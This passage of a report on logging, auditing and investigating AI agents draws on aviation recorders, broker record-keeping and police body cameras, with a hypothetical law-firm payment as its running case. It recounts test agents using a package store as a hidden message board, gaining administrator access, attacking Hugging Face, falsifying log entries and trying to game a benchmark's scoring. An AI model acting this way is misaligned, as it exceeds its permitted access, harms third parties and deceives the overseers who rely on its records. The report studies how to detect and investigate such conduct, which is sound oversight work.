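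Nonprofits have mostly refused payment, so it is less of a problem than it looks. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. The evaluators depend on that access more than on money. After their six-day inquiry at OpenAI, METR and Redwood admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. If developers paid a levy into a common fund and the regulator assigned the evaluators, an evaluator would not lose its income or its next job for writing a harsh report.

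The hardest part is dealing with a company that refuses access. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation, but the signatories can't penalize a company that refuses. Transluce's practice of publishing each refusal is a good start and costs nothing. A law could add a deadline, after which a regulator decides whether the refusal was justified. It could also set a default penalty, such as barring the company from using the model for certain work until the evaluator has seen what it asked for.

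Without waiting for a law, the law firm's clients could require in their contracts that if the firm refuses to open a session the auditor has selected, a partner must approve every payment the agent makes from their accounts until the firm opens the session.

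## Investigating an incident and testing the system

An investigator starts from a known problem, such as the £84,000 payment, whereas an auditor who samples sessions may never find one. But the investigator often has little time before some of the evidence is deleted. Under its own rules, the law firm keeps the text behind a payment that large. But if the supplier rents its model from OpenAI on standard terms, OpenAI may delete its copy of the negotiation after 30 days. The money left on 14 September, so if a clerk spots the payment on a statement that arrives on 1 October, the firm has 13 days to ask for that copy.

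### The order of work

The firm should first stop the agent from paying anyone else by withdrawing its bank password at the gateway. Wiping the agent's machine would also stop it, but would destroy evidence. The investigation can then go in this order:

1. Freeze the records. Suspend deletion for the task and anything linked to it, copy the logs, and send a hash of the copy to the outside witness. Keep the exact versions of the model, instructions and tools as well.
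2. Collect the counterparties' logs. Ask the bank and the supplier on the same day to preserve their records, and request the raw entries, not a summary.
3. Build one timeline from all the logs, with every time in UTC and a note of which log each entry came from.
4. Mark everything that rests on the agent's own account. This includes its reasoning, its messages and any log it could have edited.
5. State the gaps, meaning periods without records and questions that nobody could answer.

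If an investigator asks the agent why it paid, the model will readily generate a plausible explanation, but it will do so from the same transcript the investigator already has.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and one another, but they could all reach Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for them, and they used it as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

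Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company had detected it earlier that week. Hugging Face had worked out that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but did not know whose it was. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

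OpenAI had seen several signs of trouble by then:

| Date | What someone at OpenAI could see | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Training continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the board; on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
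| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed under the agents' traffic | OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access, rebuilt Artifactory and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nothing that anyone recognised | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI investigated and began shutting down the tests |

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another company, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory. The two companies identified the attacker by comparing records, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. They might have done so three days sooner if they had compared records when OpenAI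 contacted Hugging Face on 17 July.

The most instructive of these signs is the alert of 27 June, which came 23 days before OpenAI made the connection. The monitoring tool worked and the responders found the message board, but they let the test continue. A written rule requiring a test to stop if agents communicate in unplanned ways might have changed that decision, though better logs wouldn't have. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate.

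### What the records could support

Some of the evidence was gone before anyone started investigating. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, the new copy contained none of the earlier messages. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old storage, but METR's team saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. OpenAI copied the later message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the systems that ran the board, so they could have deleted messages. METR considers this unlikely but can't rule it out.

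Hugging Face's evidence was also weakened by coming partly from the attacker's own records. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the company explains that it recovered about 17,600 actions, dated from 9 to 13 July, from the agent's logs on a rented sandbox that the agent had used. A careful timeline would note that these actions came from the agent's logs.

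The companies and the investigators also interpreted the agents' purpose differently. Hugging Face reasonably inferred from the agents' searches that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, which had the agents' reasoning and messages, found that they had already worked out how to generate the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could pass off those answers as legitimate. OpenAI's report, published on the same day as METR's, still describes an attempt to steal solutions. METR's explanation looks stronger because the agents' reasoning is consistent with tens of thousands of messages and with how the agents spent their time.

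OpenAI's transcripts gave only rough start and end times for each agent, so METR had to estimate the timeline. It looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time and spaced the steps between them evenly. For example, if an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 11:00 at step 160, METR would put step 130 at 10:30. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions to check the method. A time field like the one in the law firm's payment record would have made these estimates unnecessary. Even the dates of human decisions can differ between sources. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI staff, dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does.

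At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, since its search missed at least one known case. The 7% covers only agents that had used the message board, not the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if METR received a different copy of the records, so an investigator would want to know which copy each meant. A tamper-evident log would also have preserved the false entries.

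### Limits the investigators stated

METR's team first had to find out how much of the incident its transcripts covered, so it drew 100 board messages at random and searched for the agent that had written each one. Its first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. In the final set, the team traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely or certain author.

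METR concludes that the agents in its final set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is probably right, but one message in a sample of 100 was unexplained, so authors outside the set could still have produced nearly 5%. The transcripts contain only slightly over 90% of the board's activity, because some end early and others lost entries when the agents' containers reset.

The team also couldn't read most of the transcripts it had, many of which were millions of tokens long. Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts were only one million tokens long, one person reading 1,000 tokens every ten seconds would need more than two years of working time to read them all. METR therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the team didn't catch for some time.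 It missed a large amount of data for one draft chart, and it also invented differences between two datasets. METR noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and warns that Sol could have deliberately misled the team without anyone noticing.

Hugging Face first sent its logs to commercial models, whose safety filters rejected them because they contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The company recommends choosing and checking such a model before an incident.

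### Whether the inquiry was independent

METR calls its inquiry an excellent precedent for independent investigations. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, is more reserved. It reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July and still hasn't published the prompt it gave its agents. METR gives the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all its transcripts date from 7 July or later. The objection that METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies also applies to this inquiry.

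The terms of access gave OpenAI a good deal of control:

- OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions.
- The team worked at OpenAI for six days, spread over three visits. It had planned for two days, and OpenAI invited it back twice.
- It couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.
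- OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free model access.

METR could say publicly whether the redactions mattered. It states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

Despite these terms, the report differs from OpenAI's account on the motive and apparently on the tampering. METR also had some leverage. On 3 August it asked for broader data, but OpenAI preferred to go ahead with the existing transcripts and a note about their limits. In its next draft, METR warned that these transcripts contained only a minority of the activity. OpenAI confirmed this with its own check and then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. The prospect of METR publishing the warning may well have helped persuade OpenAI to supply them.

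The inquiry's scope limits it more seriously than the redactions do. It did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how good OpenAI's own investigation was, or how the behaviour arose in training. Almost everything known about why staff let the test continue on 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI. The inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't show whether OpenAI's staff acted reasonably.

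METR had proposed a much broader inquiry in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026), METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of serious misbehaviour by agents, and independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst cases. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in a May report. The table compares the access METR proposed with the access it got at OpenAI.

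| METR's proposal | The OpenAI inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had locked away the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Read complete transcripts or use the original test environments | About 1,300 nearly complete transcripts |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
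| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The Decoder reports that METR also accepts narrower first inquiries, because they can establish basic facts quickly. The August report fits that description. A full inquiry would still have to determine where the behaviour came from and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would address it.

A developer that wanted a more independent inquiry could agree to certain terms before the next incident. The inquiry should cover the period from the earliest recorded warning, which in this case was in May, until the victim has been told. The investigators should choose which transcripts they read. The developer should preserve the model so that they can run it under supervision. Redactions should fit categories listed in advance, as they do for METR's permanent team at Anthropic. Even with these terms, a company could refuse to invite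 anyone, whereas air accident investigators don't need an airline's invitation.

### Eighty-four days to a notice

OpenAI took much longer to discover another case, the access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. It discovered the access sometime in August, 44 to 74 days later, and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

A log of outgoing connections would probably have shortened the first delay most. The log would need to record which test run made each connection, and a person or program would have to compare the destinations with a list of permitted addresses every day. Unless the portal was on that list, this check would have flagged it by 19 June. The check doesn't need access to prompts or responses, so it would also work at a customer with zero data retention. If agents also had to identify themselves in their requests, the portal's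 operator could have asked OpenAI about the visit directly.

Missing records are a weaker explanation for the second delay. A list of the data the agent touched would have helped OpenAI decide what to tell the government, but a company can send a first notice before it knows everything. The law firm could adopt the 72-hour deadline that the GDPR generally sets for reporting a personal data breach to the authorities. With a daily check and that deadline, a notice about an event on 18 June would go out by 22 June.

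### Four tests to run beforehand

A firm can find most of the faults in its log before it needs the log to investigate a real incident, by planting harmless events and then looking for them in the log. The law firm could send £1 to an account it owns, request a payment that the gateway should refuse, have a sub-agent open a dummy invoice, and run a script that contacts a test address without using the gateway. Whoever plants the events keeps a list of them where no agent can read it.

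Each planted event should appear in the log with all eight fields. If the firm plants 20 events and all appear, it can be 95% confident only that the log misses fewer than about 14% of such events. If it plants 300 and all appear, that limit falls to 1%, so automating the planting is worthwhile. OpenAI is adding tripwires and automated probes to its research systems for a similar purpose.

Planted events cover only the failures that someone thought of. A comparison with counterparties' records can find others. Suppose the bank's records contain 1,000 payments from the agent's account in a given week, and the firm finds a matching log entry for 985 of them:

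missing share = (1,000 − 985) ÷ 1,000 = 1.5%

At that rate, 750 of 50,000 payments a year would have no record. The firm should match payments by the bank's reference number, because two payments of the same amount on the same day are easy to confuse. It should then examine each of the 15 missing payments. If all 15 were made within ten minutes, the recorder probably crashed. If they are spread over the week and all came from scripts, the agent can bypass the gateway, which is much worse.

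The firm should also check that each payment in the log appears on the bank statement, because an entry without a matching payment could be a failed order or a false record. For messages, the firm can use the supplier's log instead of the bank statement. For internal memos, it has to rely on planted events.

The firm also needs to measure its time to detection, from when the planted event happens to when a person takes the right action, because a complete log is of little use if nobody reads it in time. The alert of 27 June shows why the measurement shouldn't end at the alert. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Because the first 30 minutes start only when the activity surfaces, a monitor that took two days to detect it could still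 meet that target. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but an attack is easier to detect once people have studied it for months.

The average response time can be misleading. If staff respond to eight of ten planted events within an hour, respond to another after three days and miss the last, the average for the nine they noticed is about nine hours. The firm should report the typical time, the longest time and the number missed. It should also plant some of the events at weekends. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day.

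The last test is a timed reconstruction. The firm stages an incident, writes down what happened and seals the account. It then gives a tester who wasn't involved the date and amount of a payment, the usual access to the logs, and one working day to find out who authorised it, what the agent had read, which rule allowed it and whether anyone has changed the record. The tester may use the firm's analysis model, which also shows whether the model's safety filters block the evidence.

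Afterwards, the firm compares the tester's answers with the sealed account and sorts them into correct, wrong and "can't tell". A confident wrong answer is the worst result, because in a real dispute the firm might send it to a client. Questions the tester had to ask the engineer who built the agent also count as failures, since the engineer may have left by the time of a real incident.

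## Lessons from professions that record their work

Planted events and timed reconstructions can show that the law firm's log works this month, but not whether it will still work in ten years, when the people who set it up have left and a new manager questions why the recorder needs its own machine. Airlines and US securities firms have kept compulsory records for decades, and police officers have worn cameras long enough for researchers to test them in large trials.

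Another profession's system is worth copying for AI agents if it meets four conditions:

- The recorded party can't switch off the recorder.
- Someone reads the record.
- A gap in the record costs something to whoever could have prevented it.
- The record captures what matters.

At the law firm, both the agent and the firm itself are recorded. A well-placed gateway can prevent the agent from turning off the recording. But a fine doesn't deter an agent, so any penalty for gaps in the record has to fall on the firm or the company that supplied the software.

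### Flight recorders

An airliner carries two recorders in cases that can survive a crash, and each overwrites its oldest material. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed, engine power and control positions, and keeps at least the last 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' speech, their radio traffic and background noise in the cockpit. Many keep only two hours, although international standards now require 25 hours on new large airliners.

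Two hours of recording is sometimes too little. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet soon after take-off. The crew landed safely, but nobody cut power to the cockpit voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the whole event. The law firm could lose evidence in the same way if a supplier first complained about a small payment in week five, after the firm had deleted the text.

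Pilots can also stop a recorder, because on many aircraft they can reach its circuit breaker in case of an electrical fire. In 1997, both recorders on a SilkAir jet stopped before it dived into an Indonesian river, and US investigators suspected that someone had deliberately cut the power to the voice recorder. An AI agent never has to deal with a fire, so the firm has no reason to let it turn off its own logging.

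Regulators have required flight recorders to store more measurements after accidents in which investigators lacked one they needed. When USAir Flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, its data recorder stored only 13 measurements, which didn't include the rudder's position. Investigators took more than four years to conclude that the rudder had most likely moved the wrong way. US regulators later raised the minimum for new airliners to 88 measurements. For the law firm, the comparable detail is the name of the approver.

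Airlines also have a reason to keep the recorders working, since they can usually fly with a broken voice recorder for only a few days.

### Why crash investigators don't assign blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the rules for accident investigations in Annex 13. The rules, as worded in ICAO (2017), bar the state investigating an accident from releasing cockpit voice or image recordings for purposes other than accident investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of release outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

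That harm would arise because pilots who could lose their licence over a transcript would say less in the cockpit and less to investigators afterwards. *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020) lists prevention as the sole objective of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. An older ICAO attachment to Annex 13 adds that crews may see the voice recorder as an invasion of privacy that other professions don't face.

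Courts can still get the recordings in some cases. Under a US statute in ICAO's list of national laws, a judge first listens in private and may order disclosure only if a party can't get a fair trial with the transcript alone.

The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, finds the protection too narrow. Annex 13 doesn't define "cockpit voice recordings", so each state decides which recordings it covers. IFALPA's *Protection of All Cockpit Recordings* argues for covering any recording made in the cockpit, whatever device produced it. If the law firm promises not to use the gateway's log in staff appraisals, it should avoid the same gap by extending the promise to the runtime's log, which contains more about how J. Marsh works.

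The firm can copy only part of the no-blame rule. It can't promise Marsh that a court will never see the log, and a client who lost money is entitled to know who made the mistake. But it can tell staff that its reviewers want to know why the limit was £100,000 and will discipline someone only for dishonesty, which gives whoever set the limit less reason to edit the record.

Training can affect what an agent writes in much the same way that fear for their jobs can affect what people write. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating in its reasoning could learn to leave out the intention and keep cheating. Developers who want the reasoning in the log to stay informative should therefore be very careful about penalising the model for what it writes there.

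### What replaces the crash

After a crash, it is obvious that someone has to read the recorders, but the £84,000 payment looked like any other, so nobody had a reason to open the log.

Airlines face a similar problem when a dangerous flight ends in a normal landing. International standards therefore require operators of large aeroplanes to analyse data from ordinary flights. Software checks each flight for events such as an approach that was too fast or too steep, and an analyst looks at the ones it flags. At many airlines, only a go-between whom the pilots trust, often from their union, can find out who was flying. According to an ICAO manual, the expert group that revised Annex 13 also worked on rules for protecting and using recorder data in routine operations.

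The law firm could check every task for a few warning signs:

- a payment more than 10% above the last price in the negotiation
- a payment to an account that the firm has never used
- a request that the agent reworded after the gateway refused it
- a task with more than twice the usual number of steps

If the negotiation did end at £48,000, the payment was 75% too high, and the price check would have flagged it within the day. The firm would also need to name a reader for each kind of flag and set a deadline, or the flags would pile up unread. These checks can't find problems that nobody anticipated, so the firm should also keep reading its four random tasks a day.

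Aviation is a good model for the law firm's agent. The firm can copy most of the flight recorder's design and improve on its off switch. The firm has to put much more work into routinely reading logs than into investigations, because few of the agent's mistakes will be as obvious as a crash.

### Messages that US brokers must keep

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires securities brokers to keep the business messages they send and receive for at least three years. A separate industry rule requires supervisors to review some of those messages.

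For 25 years, brokers that stored these records electronically had to use a format called WORM ("write once, read many"), which nobody could overwrite. In the *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, the SEC's chair at the time compared this to burning a CD. The format suited finished documents but not databases that change all day, so many brokers ran their business on one system and copied records to another for the regulator.

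The 2022 amendments in the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* added an alternative to preventing changes to records. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) explains that a broker can instead use a system that can re-create the original record after someone changes or erases it. This option requires an audit trail of who changed what and when. The trail can identify people by a code instead of a name, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022).

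Either option would work for the law firm's action records, but an audit trail that the firm runs alone needs an outside witness, like any other log it controls. WilmerHale explains that the audit trail covers only final records, so a broker has to preserve its daily list of trades but not every version of the list during the day. The firm should not copy this exemption, because the earlier versions of an agent's records may contain the evidence, such as a payment that the gateway refused.

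Before 2022, a broker that kept its records electronically had to hire an outside company that could download them, and that company had to promise regulators access (Davis Polk, 2022). Brokers disliked this requirement, and they can now have one of their own executives make the promise instead. The older rule is better for the law firm, because under the newer one the partner who makes the promise may be the one who set the £100,000 limit.

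### The move to private phones

The archives worked, but staff could avoid them by using their own phones. In December 2021, JPMorgan paid $200 million over employees' use of WhatsApp and iMessage, according to Finance Magnates. The following year, 16 firms paid a total of $1.1 billion, and in August 2024 another 26 paid $393 million. In a later round of fines, a firm that had reported itself paid much less than it otherwise would have, according to A-Team Insight's *SEC Penalizes Twelve Firms for Recordkeeping Lapses, Totalling $63 Million in Fines*.

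The SEC counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, an average of about $24 million per action. These totals come from an SEC release in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and exclude penalties from the derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which pursued many of the same firms.

The SEC, under its new chairman Paul Atkins, gives the total in its release to criticise these cases, arguing that they identified "no direct investor harm" and misallocated its resources. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) dates the release to 7 April and quotes Atkins's new priorities as fraud, market manipulation and abuses of trust. The Bond Buyer's *SEC's Atkins criticizes off-channel comms enforcement* (2026) reports that in May he called the sweep "exactly how regulators should not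 act". Firms must still keep their messages, and Holland & Knight (2025) notes that the SEC has refused to soften earlier settlements for firms that wanted the better terms others got later.

Atkins has a point about proportion, since most of the missing messages were probably harmless. But finding no harm is weak evidence that there was none, because the messages that might reveal it were not kept. If a regulator penalises a missing record only after proving harm, a dishonest trader has a good reason to use WhatsApp.

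It is less certain whether the penalties changed behaviour. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that they made firms take record-keeping more seriously, which is plausible given that they totalled $2.3 billion. A count of private messages before and after the sweep would be better evidence.

Bankers and traders who did business over messages on their personal phones are the closest human parallel to an agent that moves to an unrecorded channel, as OpenAI's agents did when they used a package store as a message board. In both cases the official archive can look complete, so an investigator has to look elsewhere to find the gap. In the 2022 cases, the banks collected messages from the personal phones of a sample of bankers and traders. For the law firm, the nearest equivalent is the supplier's log of the negotiation.

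A bank can't easily inspect or block an employee's own phone, but the law firm owns the machine its agent runs on, so it can block every outgoing connection except those to the gateway. It should do this before it considers penalties. However, an agent can still turn any shared file or permitted service into a channel, and it can try far more of them in an hour than a trader would.

Penalties matter for the people who decide whether to close those channels. Suppose a software supplier saves £2,000 a year by leaving a route unrecorded, and the firm discovers one in 20 such routes. The supplier's expected loss exceeds its saving only if the penalty is above £40,000. The firm could put a penalty of that size in the contract, with a large discount for a supplier that reports a gap before anyone finds it. Unlike the SEC's enforcement, a contract penalty doesn't weaken when the government changes.

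The securities model therefore passes the test on gaps, at least as the SEC applied it until early 2025, but fails the test on control because employees could still use their private phones. An AI agent's deployer can block access to private channels more easily than a bank can.

### Police cameras in Washington, DC

Police officers usually start and stop their own body cameras. Supporters hoped that both officers and the public would behave better on film, and early results were encouraging. In the small police department of Rialto, California, officers used force about half as often on shifts with cameras as on shifts without them.

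The largest trial took place in Washington, DC. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) reports results for 2,224 officers followed for at least seven months. The researchers randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 officers and left the other 1,035 without. They randomized separately within each of seven police districts and three special units, so that a quiet district couldn't end up with most of the cameras. They published their analysis plan before they obtained the results.

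Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, against 14 for the others, but the two groups barely differed in behaviour. Yokum and colleagues estimate that cameras led to 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 87. The 95% range runs from about 97 fewer to 245 more, which is consistent with no effect. The estimate for complaints was 57 more per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 41, and none of the other outcomes changed significantly either.

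The researchers considered whether officers without cameras might have behaved better because a colleague was recording, since about a third of calls involved both groups. But neither group's record changed after the cameras arrived. They also considered whether passers-by with phones might already have had whatever effect cameras can have, but the result was the same at night, when fewer people film.

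Officers also rarely left their cameras off. On 98% of days in 2016, the department had at least one video for each call that an officer with a camera attended, and on the other days it had video for an average of 96% of those calls. This check compared the videos with dispatch records, which the officers on patrol didn't control, much as the law firm can use the bank statement to find payments missing from its log.

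### Who decides when to record

In Washington, officers mostly obeyed a general order on when to record. Other forces gave officers more discretion. *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) reports on ten trials in eight forces, with 2,122 officers. The researchers randomised shifts instead of people, so the same officer would wear a camera on some shifts and not on others. On average, cameras had no effect on the use of force, but it rose at some sites and fell at others. Assaults on officers were 15% higher on camera shifts, although the increase was no longer statistically significant without the two smallest sites.

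The trial rules required officers to record every encounter, apart from a few agreed exceptions such as talks with informants, and to tell people that the camera was on. Some forces ignored this. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, therefore sorted the sites by how closely they had followed the rules:

| What officers did | Sites | Use of force on camera shifts, compared with other shifts |
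|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules on all shifts | 3 | 37% lower |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts, but left cameras off on other shifts | 3 | 71% higher |
| Chose when to record on all shifts | 4 | No difference |

These figures suggest that a recorder helps when officers can't choose what to record and may do harm when they can. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Cameras were assigned to shifts at random, but compliance with the rules was not random, and a police force disciplined enough to follow them may differ in other ways. The three sites where use of force fell had only 160 officers between them, and two of those sites were the tiny ones that accounted for most of the rise in assaults.

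Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers switched cameras on when a situation was already getting worse, and that doing so in a tense moment made people angrier. Only the second could explain the increase in force, because the researchers counted force across the whole shift, whether or not the camera was on. Officers who had footage may also have reported incidents they would otherwise have left out.

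A larger body of evidence suggests the same, but less clearly. In *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 studies and found 16.6% fewer complaints but no clear effect on police use of force. They think restricting officers' discretion to turn cameras on and off may reduce use of force, but say this needs more research.

Agents won't get angry about being recorded, so the useful lesson for the law firm is about when to record. Some agent software gives the model a tool for writing notes to the log. An agent that has to call this tool is like an officer who has to press a button to start a camera. If the agent forgets to call it, or works around a rule without calling it, the log will lack the entry an investigator needs. The gateway should record every call automatically. If the firm wants exceptions for sensitive matters,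 it should seal the text of those calls but still keep the action record.

### Footage that nobody watches

A camera is unlikely to deter an officer who knows that nobody will watch the video. Philadelphia's police had collected 560,000 hours of footage since 2015, but couldn't tell Axios how much of it anyone had reviewed except in response to a specific complaint (Axios' *Philadelphia Police body camera footage remains largely unreviewed* (2023)). Experts recommended that supervisors audit at least 10%, which would be 56,000 hours, or about 33 years of work for one person.

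Chicago set a more modest target, requiring each watch operations lieutenant to review one randomly selected recording a day, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Random Reviews of Body Worn Camera Recordings* (2019). Reviewing so few recordings can show whether officers are using their cameras properly, but it would rarely catch an isolated act of misconduct.

The Brennan Center's *Accountability* (2019) compared police departments' policies and found that many require a written reason when footage is missing, but only a few specify what happens to an officer who breaks the rules. Officers may still be punished under general disciplinary rules.

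Software may solve the problem of getting recordings reviewed. In Aurora, Colorado, a program reviewed all body-camera footage from 220 officers for six months. Incidents of profanity, insults and threats fell by 57%, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. The city then let the $250,000 contract expire. Better evidence comes from two randomised trials in large US agencies, whose results *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) describes as "mixed but positive".

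This is more encouraging for the law firm than the Washington result. Its log is already text, which software can read more easily than video, and the firm can change the agent's instructions the same afternoon instead of retraining 220 people. But a log that nobody acts on will probably improve an agent's behaviour no more than the cameras improved policing in Washington.

Police cameras mainly show what to avoid when overseeing agents. The officers being recorded often control when the cameras are on, and there is often more footage than anyone can watch. Washington's comparison of videos with dispatch records is the practice most worth copying.

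### The four conditions at the law firm

| Condition | Flight recorders | Securities records | Police cameras | The law firm's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded party can't switch off the recorder | Mostly met; pilots can often cut the power | Not met; staff can use private phones | Often not met; officers press the button | Met if the gateway records every call from another machine and the firm blocks other routes |
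| Someone reads the record | Met, after accidents and through routine checks | Partly met; supervisors review some messages | Rarely met without a complaint or software | Met if software checks every task and a named person reads the flags and the daily sample |
| A gap costs something | Met; the aircraft soon has to stop flying | Met until early 2025; weaker since | Seldom specified | Met if payments stop when the recorder does and suppliers pay for gaps they cause |
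| The record captures what matters | Mostly met, after accidents exposed missing measurements | Met for final messages, but not for drafts | Partly met; the camera misses what happens before recording or out of view | Met for payments if all eight fields are present; weaker for errors inside a memo |

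## Lessons from professions with observers or secrecy duties

The law firm's log is least useful for finding errors inside a memo, because only someone who understands the case can recognise them. Banks, fishing boats and nuclear plants also do things that no recorder fully captures, so governments send people to observe them. Lawyers and bankers must keep what they know secret, but the law makes them disclose some of it when a client uses them for a crime. The law firm's agent needs both human observers and a duty of secrecy with a similar exception, because anyone who watches it work will read privileged files.

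The four conditions for copying a profession's records also apply to observers: the people watched can't switch off the recorder, someone reads the record, gaps have consequences, and the record captures what matters. It also matters whether observers can keep up with the work and whether they can report a harm without exposing everything else they have seen.

### Bank examiners

Teams of government examiners work year-round at the largest US banks, some from desks inside the bank. They can read any record, from loan files to board minutes, and question executives under oath. A federal statute lets a bank show them privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. Law firms have no such statute, and in some countries the privilege may be lost even if the client consents to an observer in writing.

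Examiners can also order a bank to fix problems. They usually start with a confidential finding called a "matter requiring attention", or a more urgent version that requires immediate attention. If the bank doesn't fix the problems, they can negotiate a written agreement, issue a binding order, impose fines or remove executives.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had a dedicated team of examiners from 2021 and failed on 10 March 2023. Depositors had withdrawn over $40 billion the day before, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion that day. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but admitted that its own supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* and the Federal Reserve's longer chapter on supervision contain most of the sequence:

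| Date | What examiners knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Three yearly examinations showed weak management of interest-rate risk | Issued no finding on it until November 2022 |
| 2 November 2021 | The bank's plans and stress tests for a shortage of cash were inadequate | Issued six findings; considered a lower governance rating but decided they lacked the evidence |
| 31 May 2022 | The board, risk management and internal audit had fundamental weaknesses | Issued three urgent findings |
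| 17 August 2022 | Governance was deficient | Lowered the rating, then began drafting an agreement |
| 1 December 2022 | Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and the bank's securities had lost much of their value | Sent a memo to senior officials |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank had failed | The agreement was still a draft |

Examiners saw the cash problem at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) 16 months before the bank failed. When it failed, SVB had 31 open findings, which Reuters puts at three times the average for a bank of its size. About half concerned computer systems, data and suppliers, including one on how the bank logged access to its systems. A long list of findings can look like strict supervision even while the most important one remains unresolved.

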